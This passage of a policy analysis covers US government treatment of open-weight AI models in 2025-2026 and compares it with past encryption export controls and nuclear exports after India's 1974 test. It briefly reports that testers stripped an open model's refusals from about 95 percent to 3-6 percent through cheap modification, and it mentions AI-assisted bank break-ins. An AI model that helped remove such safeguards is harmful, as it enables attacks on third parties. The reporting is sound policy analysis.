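Because closed models did the damage, attention must also have turned to OpenAI and Anthropic. The break-ins do not show that open models are safer, since an agent running on an equally capable open model could do the same in the same faulty test set-up. Dario Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models, and Bloomberg described the exemption as a setback for him. Even the five Democratic senators who wrote to Trump on the day of the meeting asked only for permanent testing of the most advanced American models. They also worried that unpredictable restrictions would make cheaper Chinese alternatives more attractive.

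Testing open models before release is not especially difficult, because the NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do, and testers can measure that in both open and closed models. An open model may need more work, because testers should also remove its safeguards and fine-tune it as an attacker would. Testing is harder after publication, when thousands of people can produce modified versions and no single developer can submit them. That is a reason to test early, and the plan to include open models suggests that officials did not consider testing them impossible.

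The simplest explanation for the exemption is that the framework was for the models most capable at hacking, and open models were not yet among them. Dahlkamp and colleagues described open models as less capable than the best American models, and the UK institute had put them four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. On that reading, the exemption had almost no downside for officials in August. It pleased the industry during the row over Kimi K3, and officials could drop it when an open model caught up, the condition WIRED reported.

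Waiting could take too long. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners on 26 June. If the institute's estimate of the lag between closed and open models holds, an open model of similar hacking ability should appear between late October 2026 and late January 2027. A change promised in August for "the coming months" could easily arrive after that. Officials would also need a developer willing to give them the 30 days before release for testing. If the test went badly, they could give a closed model to trusted partners first and hold back the public version until the safeguards improved. With an open model, they could ask for the same head start for defenders, but they would have to persuade the developer to postpone publication.

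## Funding and proposed laws for American open models

A grant, a purchasing contract or an act of Congress is harder to undo than an unpublished testing rule, because it gives someone a budget or a legal claim to defend. By December 2026, the Action Plan's praise for open models had led to little funding and no law, but several proposals would change that.

### Money and programmes since July 2025

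In August 2025, three weeks after the plan, the National Science Foundation awarded the research institute Ai2 $75 million to build fully open models for scientists, and Nvidia contributed another $77 million. This is the best-known federal grant for open models, but the plan can't have started it, because the foundation spends many months choosing projects of this size. The sum is small by industry standards. Two months later, the American startup Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build open models.

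Several companies have published weights since the plan, though OpenAI had announced its release beforehand and Nvidia's Nemotron series already existed. Newer American models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Reflection's Beam, and Inkling from Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Meta also plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Tech Policy Press. The AI education company SmarterX reports that Thinking Machines has proposed releasing models in stages, from monitored access to full publication, and widening access only when the evidence supports it. None of these programmes obliges a company to publish its next model. The two main industry coalitions (the signatories of the July 2026 letter and Nvidia's security alliance) formed a year after the plan, when companies feared a ban on Chinese models.

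On 1 September 2026 a House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, five days after its introduction. Its sponsor, Republican Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), says the Commerce Department would support American open models by identifying barriers to adoption and working with companies. The bill would also publicise the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It closely resembles the Action Plan's recommendation to help smaller businesses adopt open models, but if enacted it would bind later commerce secretaries.

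### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the findings of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. In this version of the lock-in argument, price and performance create dependence without official praise.

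The committees' figures on use are hard to interpret. Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, gives what appears to be the same figure, for February 2025 to February 2026, and puts the American share at 36.5 percent. The Chinese lead was therefore under five points. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a company can download a model many times without using it, or download it once and run it for years.

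OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Uren (2026) reports in Lawfare that 60 percent of its American traffic in August 2026 went to open models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter doesn't record models that companies run on their own machines. But it also misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the 60 percent figure could be too high for the whole economy.

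OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, so its figures overstate open models' share of spending. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If open models handled 60 of every 100 tokens at one cent each and closed models handled the other 40 at 30 cents each, customers would spend 60 cents on open models and $12 on closed ones. Open models would then receive less than 5 percent of the money.

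The three company cases are better evidence of dependence:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility".
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.
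- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in ways it called "non-trivial", meaning that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

DoorDash also told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Anysphere has less reason to stay with Chinese models. It told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, and its owner, SpaceX, develops its own Grok models. These companies do not look locked in yet, though the time DoorDash would need to replace embedded models may be an early sign of the increasing returns that Pierson described.

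The committees also found that Washington had not achieved what the Action Plan called for. Sixteen months after the White House said the country needed leading open models, the best American one was tenth in the independent ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. They mainly recommend a national programme that would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. Federal agencies would provide steady demand by buying what the developers produce. The same day, the chairmen asked Trump to open federal computing resources to these developers and have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

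If Washington adopted the programme, it would create beneficiaries with a reason to defend it, which the 2025 plan mostly did not. Developers would depend on public computing power, and agencies would build systems around their models. "Lawful access" would go furthest, because it could let open developers distil American closed models with the government's approval. Uren expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to resist it fiercely. Both companies would lose revenue to open developers, so the programme would also create organised opponents.

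In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. They would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on such models, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Private companies could still download Chinese models for ordinary business.

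### A dangerous open model and the response to it

The House investigation also contains new evidence that open models can be dangerous. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open model so far. According to Bot Mutiny, testers cut the share of dangerous requests the model refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, for an estimated $4,400. Being on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist did not stop Zhipu from publishing the model.

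The committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. But a five-month lag is within the UK institute's July estimate of four to seven months, so the lag has not clearly shrunk. An open model has now reached a level at which an American developer had held back a closed one, though.

An attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October. Press accounts cited by the committees attribute the attack to a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. On the reversal view, harm of this kind will lead to restrictions on open models. The chairmen did call for restrictions, but only on Chinese models, and they recommended building more American ones, which attackers could misuse in the same way. In the wording that Uren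 quotes, the government would offer developers shared testing rather than make it a condition for publishing.

### Making companies disclose Chinese models

According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on 18 November, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed the milder measure of making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. At the time, it was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

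The plan resembles the "regulatory risk" that Dean Ball predicted in July. It would put no limit on publishing weights, and it might help American open models by making Chinese ones embarrassing to use. But officials would have to decide how much fine-tuning turns a Chinese model into an American one. Composer 2 would be a hard case, and the Manhattan Institute notes that developers built some of the year's largest American open releases on Chinese models. The plan would also embarrass the government, since Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

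### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute would tie open releases to the antitrust "safe harbor" that the leading laboratories are asking Congress for. This protection from liability would let them cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. The Institute notes that American companies publish open models voluntarily and irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next one. The laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

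American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors that share information about attackers would probably be safe, but an agreement to delay a dangerous model or refuse certain customers could look like collusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working together on safety could draw scrutiny from regulators. With a safe harbor, the laboratories would know in advance what they may do.

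Any laboratory that claimed this protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first need to pass an independent risk evaluation. Once the weights were public, cloud companies could all host the same model and compete on price, which is how Chinese models became so cheap. A laboratory that did not want to publish could give up the protection, so the proposal is voluntary, whereas *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) would require laboratories to release small models.

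If a model failed the evaluation, the laboratory would not have to publish it, even if its release was scheduled. The Action Plan had no such provision. The evaluation would be an effective safeguard only if someone set the pass mark beforehand and evaluators tested the model with its protections removed.

The schedule would create pressure to pass the evaluation, because customers would plan products around the release date and politicians would want an American answer to the latest Chinese model. How strong the pressure was would depend on the consequences of failing. If failing meant losing its antitrust protection, the laboratory would have a strong reason to argue with the evaluators or choose lenient ones. If it kept the protection, it might be happy to fail, because a free version of its model would draw customers away. A sensible rule might suspend the deadline while the laboratory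 fixed the model or offered a weaker one, but limit how long it could go without publishing anything.

The timing is also difficult. The Manhattan Institute admits that the models must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and that few would meet all these conditions. Open Chinese models lag behind closed American ones, so an American release after three months would give everyone a closed model's cyber abilities before China did. A release after a year would add little risk, but few customers would want the model. Özcan and colleagues avoid a deadline by proposing tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. This puts less pressure on evaluators, but it would not give developers the predictable supply that the institute wants.

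Leading laboratories may not accept a safe harbor that requires them to publish, since one without that duty would suit them better. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that the two companies wanted closer scrutiny of open models, which David Sacks and other critics feared would entrench both companies.

### Who could undo each measure

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could end it, and how |
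|---|---|---|
| Federal grant to Ai2 | Under way | The National Science Foundation, by cancelling it; a court could restore it |
| Company releases and alliances | Voluntary | The companies, by stopping |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Through a House subcommittee | Congress, by not passing it before its term ends on 3 January 2027; once enacted, only by repeal |
| Federal computing power and purchases | Proposed | A president, by withdrawing an order; agencies, by cancelling contracts; Congress, by cutting the money |
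| Ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | In force | The Department of Homeland Security, by withdrawing its order |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | Officials, by dropping it; if it became a formal rule, the agency through a new rule, or a court |
| Antitrust safe harbor | Proposed | Congress, by repealing it or letting it expire; a court could read it narrowly |

Most of these measures would be easy to reverse, and ending support would not stop anyone from publishing weights. Support could make a restriction easier to enforce, because an agency can require safety tests from a developer that uses public computing power. The agency lacks this leverage over a company as rich as Meta, which can buy its own computing power.

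The safe harbor would probably be the hardest to undo, because laboratories would have shared information and made agreements under it. Congress could make it easier to undo by giving the law an end date, so that supporters would have to win a new vote to keep it, rather than opponents having to win one to repeal it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which already gives companies antitrust protection when they exchange information about threats, has an end date. In February 2026 Congress extended it only to the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

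### The incoming Democratic majorities

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Garbarino and Moolenaar will therefore lose their chairmanships in January, six weeks after making their recommendations. Incoming Democratic leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, data centres and surveillance. They have said little about open models, which are not among the main topics in the roundup's summary of their promises. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, has promised to investigate Nvidia's leaders over the company's dealings with China, which may weaken one of the strongest advocates for open models.

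The few earlier signs are mixed. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a transparency bill in March 2026 that exempts fully open-source models from its disclosure rules, according to LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). Depending on how regulators define "fully open-source", the exemption might not cover models published without their training data. Beyer now co-chairs a bipartisan House group on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress after AI incidents. Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors and more reporting of safety incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power could apply to open models before publication, but the incoming leaders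 have not adopted the idea.

A Democratic Congress could cut federal support for open models more easily than it could restrict them, because Congress has to approve spending every year. A restriction would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate for an override.

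## Encryption controls lifted in 2000 and not restored after September 11

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the end of 1996, the United States treated most strong encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The government then loosened the controls in steps, and from January 2000 companies could sell almost any encryption product to private customers in nearly every country. After terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, a senator called for government access to encrypted messages.

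Like open models, encryption software spreads as a file that anyone can copy. However, officials had tolerated strong encryption more than they had praised it, so the case shows how well users can resist a restriction without much official endorsement.

### Encryption as a munition

The controls applied only to exports, so Americans could use any encryption at home. But most companies did not want to pay for separate versions of a product for Americans and foreigners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the government therefore used export rules to influence what Americans could buy. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists this as one of two purposes of the controls. The other was to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would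 gradually lose the ability to read foreign messages.

Officials measured encryption strength by key length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export list. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), allowed companies to export 56-bit products without individual licences for two years if they promised to develop or sell products with "key recovery". Key recovery would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The bureau checked each company's progress every six months.

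Two features of the 1996 rule made it hard to defend. The bureau kept control of encryption software even when it was publicly available, although export law generally excluded published software (the exclusion that later protected open model weights). The rule also exempted printed books, so an American could mail a book of source code, the human-readable text of a program, to a friend in Norway but needed a licence to send the same text on a disk. Supporters of PGP, a free program for encrypting email, used this exemption by printing its source code in books, carrying them abroad and scanning them back into computers.

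Clinton also set aside the normal procedure for challenging a control when foreigners already sold the same thing. He argued that American exports could do harm even if comparable products were available elsewhere. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. The abstract of the original survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), describes development spreading to more countries. The count did not measure how good the products were or how widely they were used, but it made it harder to argue that the controls kept strong encryption from foreigners.

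### The retreat of 1998 to 2000

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to break a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Two months later the government stopped requiring key recovery plans for exports of 56-bit encryption. It also allowed exports of encryption of any strength to certain industries, according to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998).

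The larger change came on 16 September 1999. *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1999) describes a policy that let companies export products of any key length to private customers after a technical review, except to seven countries that the United States listed as state supporters of terrorism. The attorney general, Janet Reno, had warned Congress about encryption as recently as that July (McCullagh, *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, 1999), but she joined the deputy defence secretary at the White House briefing on the new policy.

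The trade news site CIOL attributed the change to a court defeat in May, bills in Congress that would have loosened the controls anyway, and industry lobbying before the 2000 election. Like the changes of 2025, this one loosened a control that companies disliked, but it followed most of a decade of argument.

The new policy took effect on 14 January 2000 through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Companies still had to submit many products for review, though they could generally start exporting 30 days after a complete request unless the bureau objected. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for retail products. Later that year, for exports to the European Union and several other countries, the government dropped the waiting period and the separate rules for government customers.

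Publicly available source code got the most generous terms, which the bureau introduced partly to take account of "open source" development. Developers could post their code online without a review if they did not charge royalties on products made with it. They only had to email the bureau the web address, or a copy of the code, by the time they posted it. People who downloaded and used the code did not have to report anything. Posting code where anyone could download it also did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. The bureau was accommodating how programmers already worked and did not claim that the country needed more open encryption.

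### What the courts settled

The court defeat of May 1999 came in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to make a political point about export rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn data into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse, and Bernstein showed that one could easily be turned into an encryption system. The State Department told him that he needed a munitions licence to publish the program, its instructions and even his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in 1995.

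In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Such a scheme might be constitutional with strict safeguards, but this one had few. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer a case to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review the final decision.

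The judges stressed that the ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, and they expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. That leaves open the question that matters most for model weights. The government had also not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, which can justify a prior restraint. A government trying to stop the release of weights that could help someone make a biological weapon would certainly make that argument. The dissenting judge thought the code was mainly a tool, because most people who obtain encryption software want to use it rather than discuss it.

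On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced its new policy, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel and withdrew its narrow ruling. The government then changed the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court without rehearing it.

That same month another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, decided *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a law professor wanted to put encryption code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would materially reduce it. The court left it to the lower court to apply this standard to the new rules.

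Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but a judge dismissed his case in 2003 after a government lawyer said that officials would not enforce several parts of them. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, quotes the judge as saying that Bernstein could return if the government made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, attributes the dismissal to lack of standing, meaning that Bernstein had not shown an injury a court could remedy. No court ruled on whether the 2000 rules were constitutional. The litigation helped persuade the government to loosen its controls, but it did not establish a firm rule against restoring them.

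### Gregg's proposal after the attacks

On 13 September 2001, two days after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, told the Senate that encryption was preventing the FBI from learning about plots in advance. He asked manufacturers to help officials get the keys to encrypted messages under court supervision, and complained that companies had refused to cooperate, mostly for competitive reasons (Gregg 2001, *H.R. 2500*, Congressional Record). *Senator Backs Off Backdoors*, a Wired report (McCullagh 2001), describes the speech as a call for a global ban on products without government backdoors, which goes further than his words that day.

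Gregg went further on 19 September. In *How to Address the Threat That Confronts Us Today* (Gregg, 2001), he called for a "new regime" for encryption and said he had a proposal that would protect both civil rights and companies' sales. To deal with foreign products, he would have required any company that wanted to sell anything in the United States to meet American security requirements for the encryption it sold anywhere in the world. That could have put pressure on a large foreign manufacturer, but not on a volunteer abroad who gave software away.

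Gregg never introduced a bill. On 16 October, 33 days after his first speech, his spokesman said he had "no intention" of doing so. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, CCIA (2001), noted that this came after its letter to him, which was dated 4 October. But his office had already told a caller on 18 September that he had no plans for legislation at that time. He seems to have been undecided from the start, so the letter is better evidence of what opponents argued than of what changed his mind.

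Opponents of built-in police access to encrypted data argued mainly that it would harm ordinary users. CCIA (2001) wrote in a letter that such access would also give criminals a new point of attack on every network, while terrorists would avoid products that had it. The letter cited a survey of 500 business-technology professionals from the weeks before the attacks, in which almost half the companies encrypted the data they stored and sent. Of those companies, 71 percent, or about a third of the whole sample, called themselves highly committed to encryption. In *Efforts to Limit Encryption Are Bad for Security*, the security expert Schneier (2001) made a similar case about power, communications and other critical systems.

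Congress was willing to expand surveillance that autumn. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Bush signed on 26 October, gave investigators wider powers to monitor communications but put no new limits on encryption. The attacks were a less direct test of encryption policy than they may seem, because no evidence emerged that the hijackers had depended on encryption, and Gregg could not show that his proposal would have stopped them.

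### The draft of 2016 and the advice of 2024

The next serious attempt to restrict encryption came after it had clearly obstructed an investigation. In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. Apple refused to write software to help, and the FBI dropped its court case in March 2016 after someone else found a way to unlock the phone.

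The next month Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft bill. It would have required companies that received a court order to hand over data in readable form or give the technical help needed to make it readable. Companies that offered end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, could not have complied without redesigning their products. Technology companies and civil liberties groups objected, the White House did not back the draft, and the senators never formally introduced it.

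By then encryption had spread much further than in 2001. In the same month as the draft, WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption for its more than one billion users, using a protocol whose code was publicly available. In December a bipartisan working group from two House committees concluded that weakening encryption would work against the national interest.

In 2024 the government disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies and stolen call records and some information about court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign spy agency had benefited from systems built for lawful surveillance, much as CCIA had warned in 2001. That December, CISA gave stronger official support for encryption by advising senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, though the FBI still wanted providers to be able to answer court orders. The advice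 came 23 years after Gregg's proposal failed, so it cannot explain that failure.

### What held the restriction off

Business adoption was probably the main obstacle to new restrictions. Gregg's proposal would have made products worse for banks, online shops and others that already relied on them, and these users could describe the harm without mentioning free speech or official promises. The United States had never restricted the use of encryption at home, so businesses had been able to start relying on it before the 2000 export reform. This helps explain why a restriction met strong resistance only 20 months after the reform, sooner than Pierson's theory of increasing returns would suggest if that reliance had begun in 2000.

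The foreign supply of encryption mattered more in 1999 than in 2001. In 1999 it weakened the case for export controls, which were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. In 2001 it made Gregg's idea less practical, but he thought he could get around it. The courts had delayed and embarrassed the government, but by 2001 they offered no dependable protection. Neither of the main rulings concerned a duty to give officials access to the keys.

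Official support was weak, but CCIA still used it in its 2001 letter, quoting the commerce secretary's statement that the 2000 reform "helps business and promotes e-commerce". The companies that defended open models in July 2026 had a much stronger endorsement and did not quote it. An official statement can therefore be useful to a lobby, but the companies that relied on encryption had enough reason to resist renewed controls without one.

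This success may not carry over to open models. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and any weakness exposes them to thieves and spies, so the government could not easily separate the security interest from the users' interest. An open model can also protect its users, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in, but users can also turn it against people who never chose to use it. A hospital that wants a better model therefore has a weaker argument against limiting dangerous releases than a bank had against a deliberate flaw in its security.

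The encryption debate also involved no danger threshold like those governments now discuss for AI. Key lengths measured how hard a message was to read without the key, and officials raised the permitted length as computers got faster. A well-designed program from 2000 could still hide a message years later, so a limit on new products would have had little effect on anyone who kept an old copy. A newer open model may be able to do things that no earlier one could, so a government has more to gain from stopping the next release.

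## Atoms for Peace and the limits on nuclear exports after India's 1974 test

American officials actively promoted civil nuclear power, whereas they had only tolerated strong encryption. From the mid-1950s the United States offered other countries reactors, fuel and training as proof of its good intentions. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Congress took almost four years to tighten the export rules, and in 1980 President Jimmy Carter overrode the new rules to keep an older fuel agreement with India in force.

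### Eisenhower's offer

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union now had atomic weapons too, and that no defence could make a city completely safe. He proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles give uranium and other material that can sustain a chain reaction to a new international agency. Its experts would use this material for farming, medicine and especially electricity for "power-starved areas" (*Atoms for Peace*, 1953, Eisenhower Library).

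Eisenhower presented the plan as evidence of national character. "My country wants to be constructive, not destructive," he told the delegates. He said the Soviet Union had to take part, so Moscow would have to explain a refusal. His officials saw the plan partly as Cold War propaganda, and it did not slow the arms race. The American arsenal grew from 841 warheads in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960.

Eisenhower acknowledged that the technology was dangerous, and he expected the knowledge behind the bomb to reach other countries, "possibly all others". But he called it a "great virtue" of the plan that governments could begin without first agreeing on worldwide inspection. This made the programme easy to start but left the hardest question for later. His reasons were less of an obstacle to restriction than those in the 2025 Action Plan, whose passage on open models mentions no danger. He wanted to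 reduce the threat of atomic war, so a later president could limit exports for the same purpose.

### Companies, agencies and foreign partners

In August 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act, which had kept reactor technology secret and in government hands. Companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse could now sell reactors abroad once Washington had signed a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government. American power companies preferred coal and hydroelectric dams and did not want nuclear plants unless the government carried much of the financial risk. The Export-Import Bank and the foreign aid agency could provide public money for foreign sales.

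The American design grew out of the navy's submarine reactors. It runs on slightly enriched uranium, which has a raised share of the isotope that splits most easily. For years few countries besides the United States could make this fuel in quantity, so each reactor sale created a customer for it. The government also trained foreign engineers, including at a school that Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened in 1955. By 1974 more than a thousand Indians had trained at American nuclear sites.

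India was among the most eager partners. It had set up an atomic energy commission in 1948, and the commission's head, the physicist Homi Bhabha, presided over the UN's first conference on peaceful nuclear energy, in Geneva in 1955. An American company, Union Carbide, exhibited a reactor there. General Electric later built India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur near Bombay. In a 1963 agreement the United States promised to supply the station's enriched uranium for 30 years, which gave India a legal claim that Eisenhower's speech had not.

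### The Canadian reactor and the American heavy water

A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs. Engineers can chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing, and use it in a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS. Canada paid $9.5 million of the roughly $17 million cost as foreign aid, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a campaign report against Canadian reactor sales. CIRUS needed heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so that unenriched uranium can keep reacting. In 1956 the United States agreed to provide it.

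In an agreement quoted by Abraham and Ramana, India promised Canada that the reactor and its products would be "employed for peaceful purposes only". It made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. Neither promise settled whether an explosion could be peaceful. American engineers were studying nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals, so the idea was less strange than it sounds.

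The State Department tried to close this gap in November 1970 by telling India that the United States would not consider it peaceful to use plutonium from CIRUS in any explosive, whatever its purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. India did not accept the American interpretation.

On 18 May 1974 India carried out what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". American intelligence had missed the preparations, partly because the Nixon administration had given the Indian programme a low priority, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). In 1972 analysts had estimated a roughly even chance that India had decided to test. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable written at the American embassy in Delhi on the day of the test, reviewed India's earlier public statements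 and found "no dissimulation". Indian officials had said that they were studying such explosions, but not what they would do.

The State Department's analysts told the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that the United States and Canada had inadvertently helped India to produce the plutonium for its 1974 test. According to the summary in the Wilson Center's *State Department cable 104613 to Consulate, Jerusalem, 'India Nuclear Explosion'* (1974), they also said that two large reactors India was building outside international inspection could eventually yield enough plutonium for 50 to 70 weapons.

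### From the test to the 1978 act

Canada reacted first, suspending nuclear cooperation with India within days and ending it in 1976 after talks on stricter terms failed. The Soviet Union supplied what Canada had withheld, as the National Security Archive notes. Moscow attached safeguards to its exports but did not criticise the test.

The United States was more cautious. In August 1974, less than three months after the explosion, an official argued in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) that there was a "compelling political need" to confront India about the heavy water, because other countries that might want a bomb were watching. But he advised waiting until the United States had finished seeking assurances about the Tarapur power station, which was already affecting the American response.

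The exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. By September 1977 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as it became known, had 15 members and common guidelines. Buyers had to promise not to use imports in any nuclear explosive, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that grew out of Eisenhower's proposal, inspect the imports. The guidelines did not require a buyer to admit inspectors to facilities it had built on its own.

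American officials also feared that unreliable supplies would push buyers to make their own fuel, which would bring them closer to a bomb. In a draft letter of September 1976, President Ford's White House called a bill on fuel assurance "the most important step" toward its non-proliferation goals (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1976). The government was therefore promising more supply while tightening controls.

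Carter signed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (U.S. Congress, 1978) on 10 March 1978, three years and almost ten months after the test. Congress combined strict conditions with several ways around them:

- A country without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and record checks) on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those it had developed alone. The condition covered applications filed more than 18 months after the act and any first shipment at least 24 months after it.
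- Exports would end to any such country that exploded a nuclear device after the act took effect, unless the president granted a waiver. India's 1974 test therefore did not count.
- Existing cooperation agreements could continue while the president tried to renegotiate them.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, would decide on export licences. If it could not approve one, the president could authorise the export by executive order, and Congress could then stop him only if both houses voted against it.

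Congress also promised a reliable supply of fuel to countries with good non-proliferation policies. The condition that affected India most, safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities, did not fully apply until March 1980, almost six years after its 1974 test.

### The Tarapur fuel

India refused safeguards on all its facilities but still expected fuel for Tarapur. In April 1978 Carter overruled the NRC and approved more than eight tonnes, according to ThePrint. The NRC itself approved another shipment in March 1979. Two requests were then outstanding, each for 19,858.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most about 2.7 percent. That enrichment is far below what a bomb needs, so the concern was the plutonium that would form in the fuel and what other buyers would conclude from an exception.

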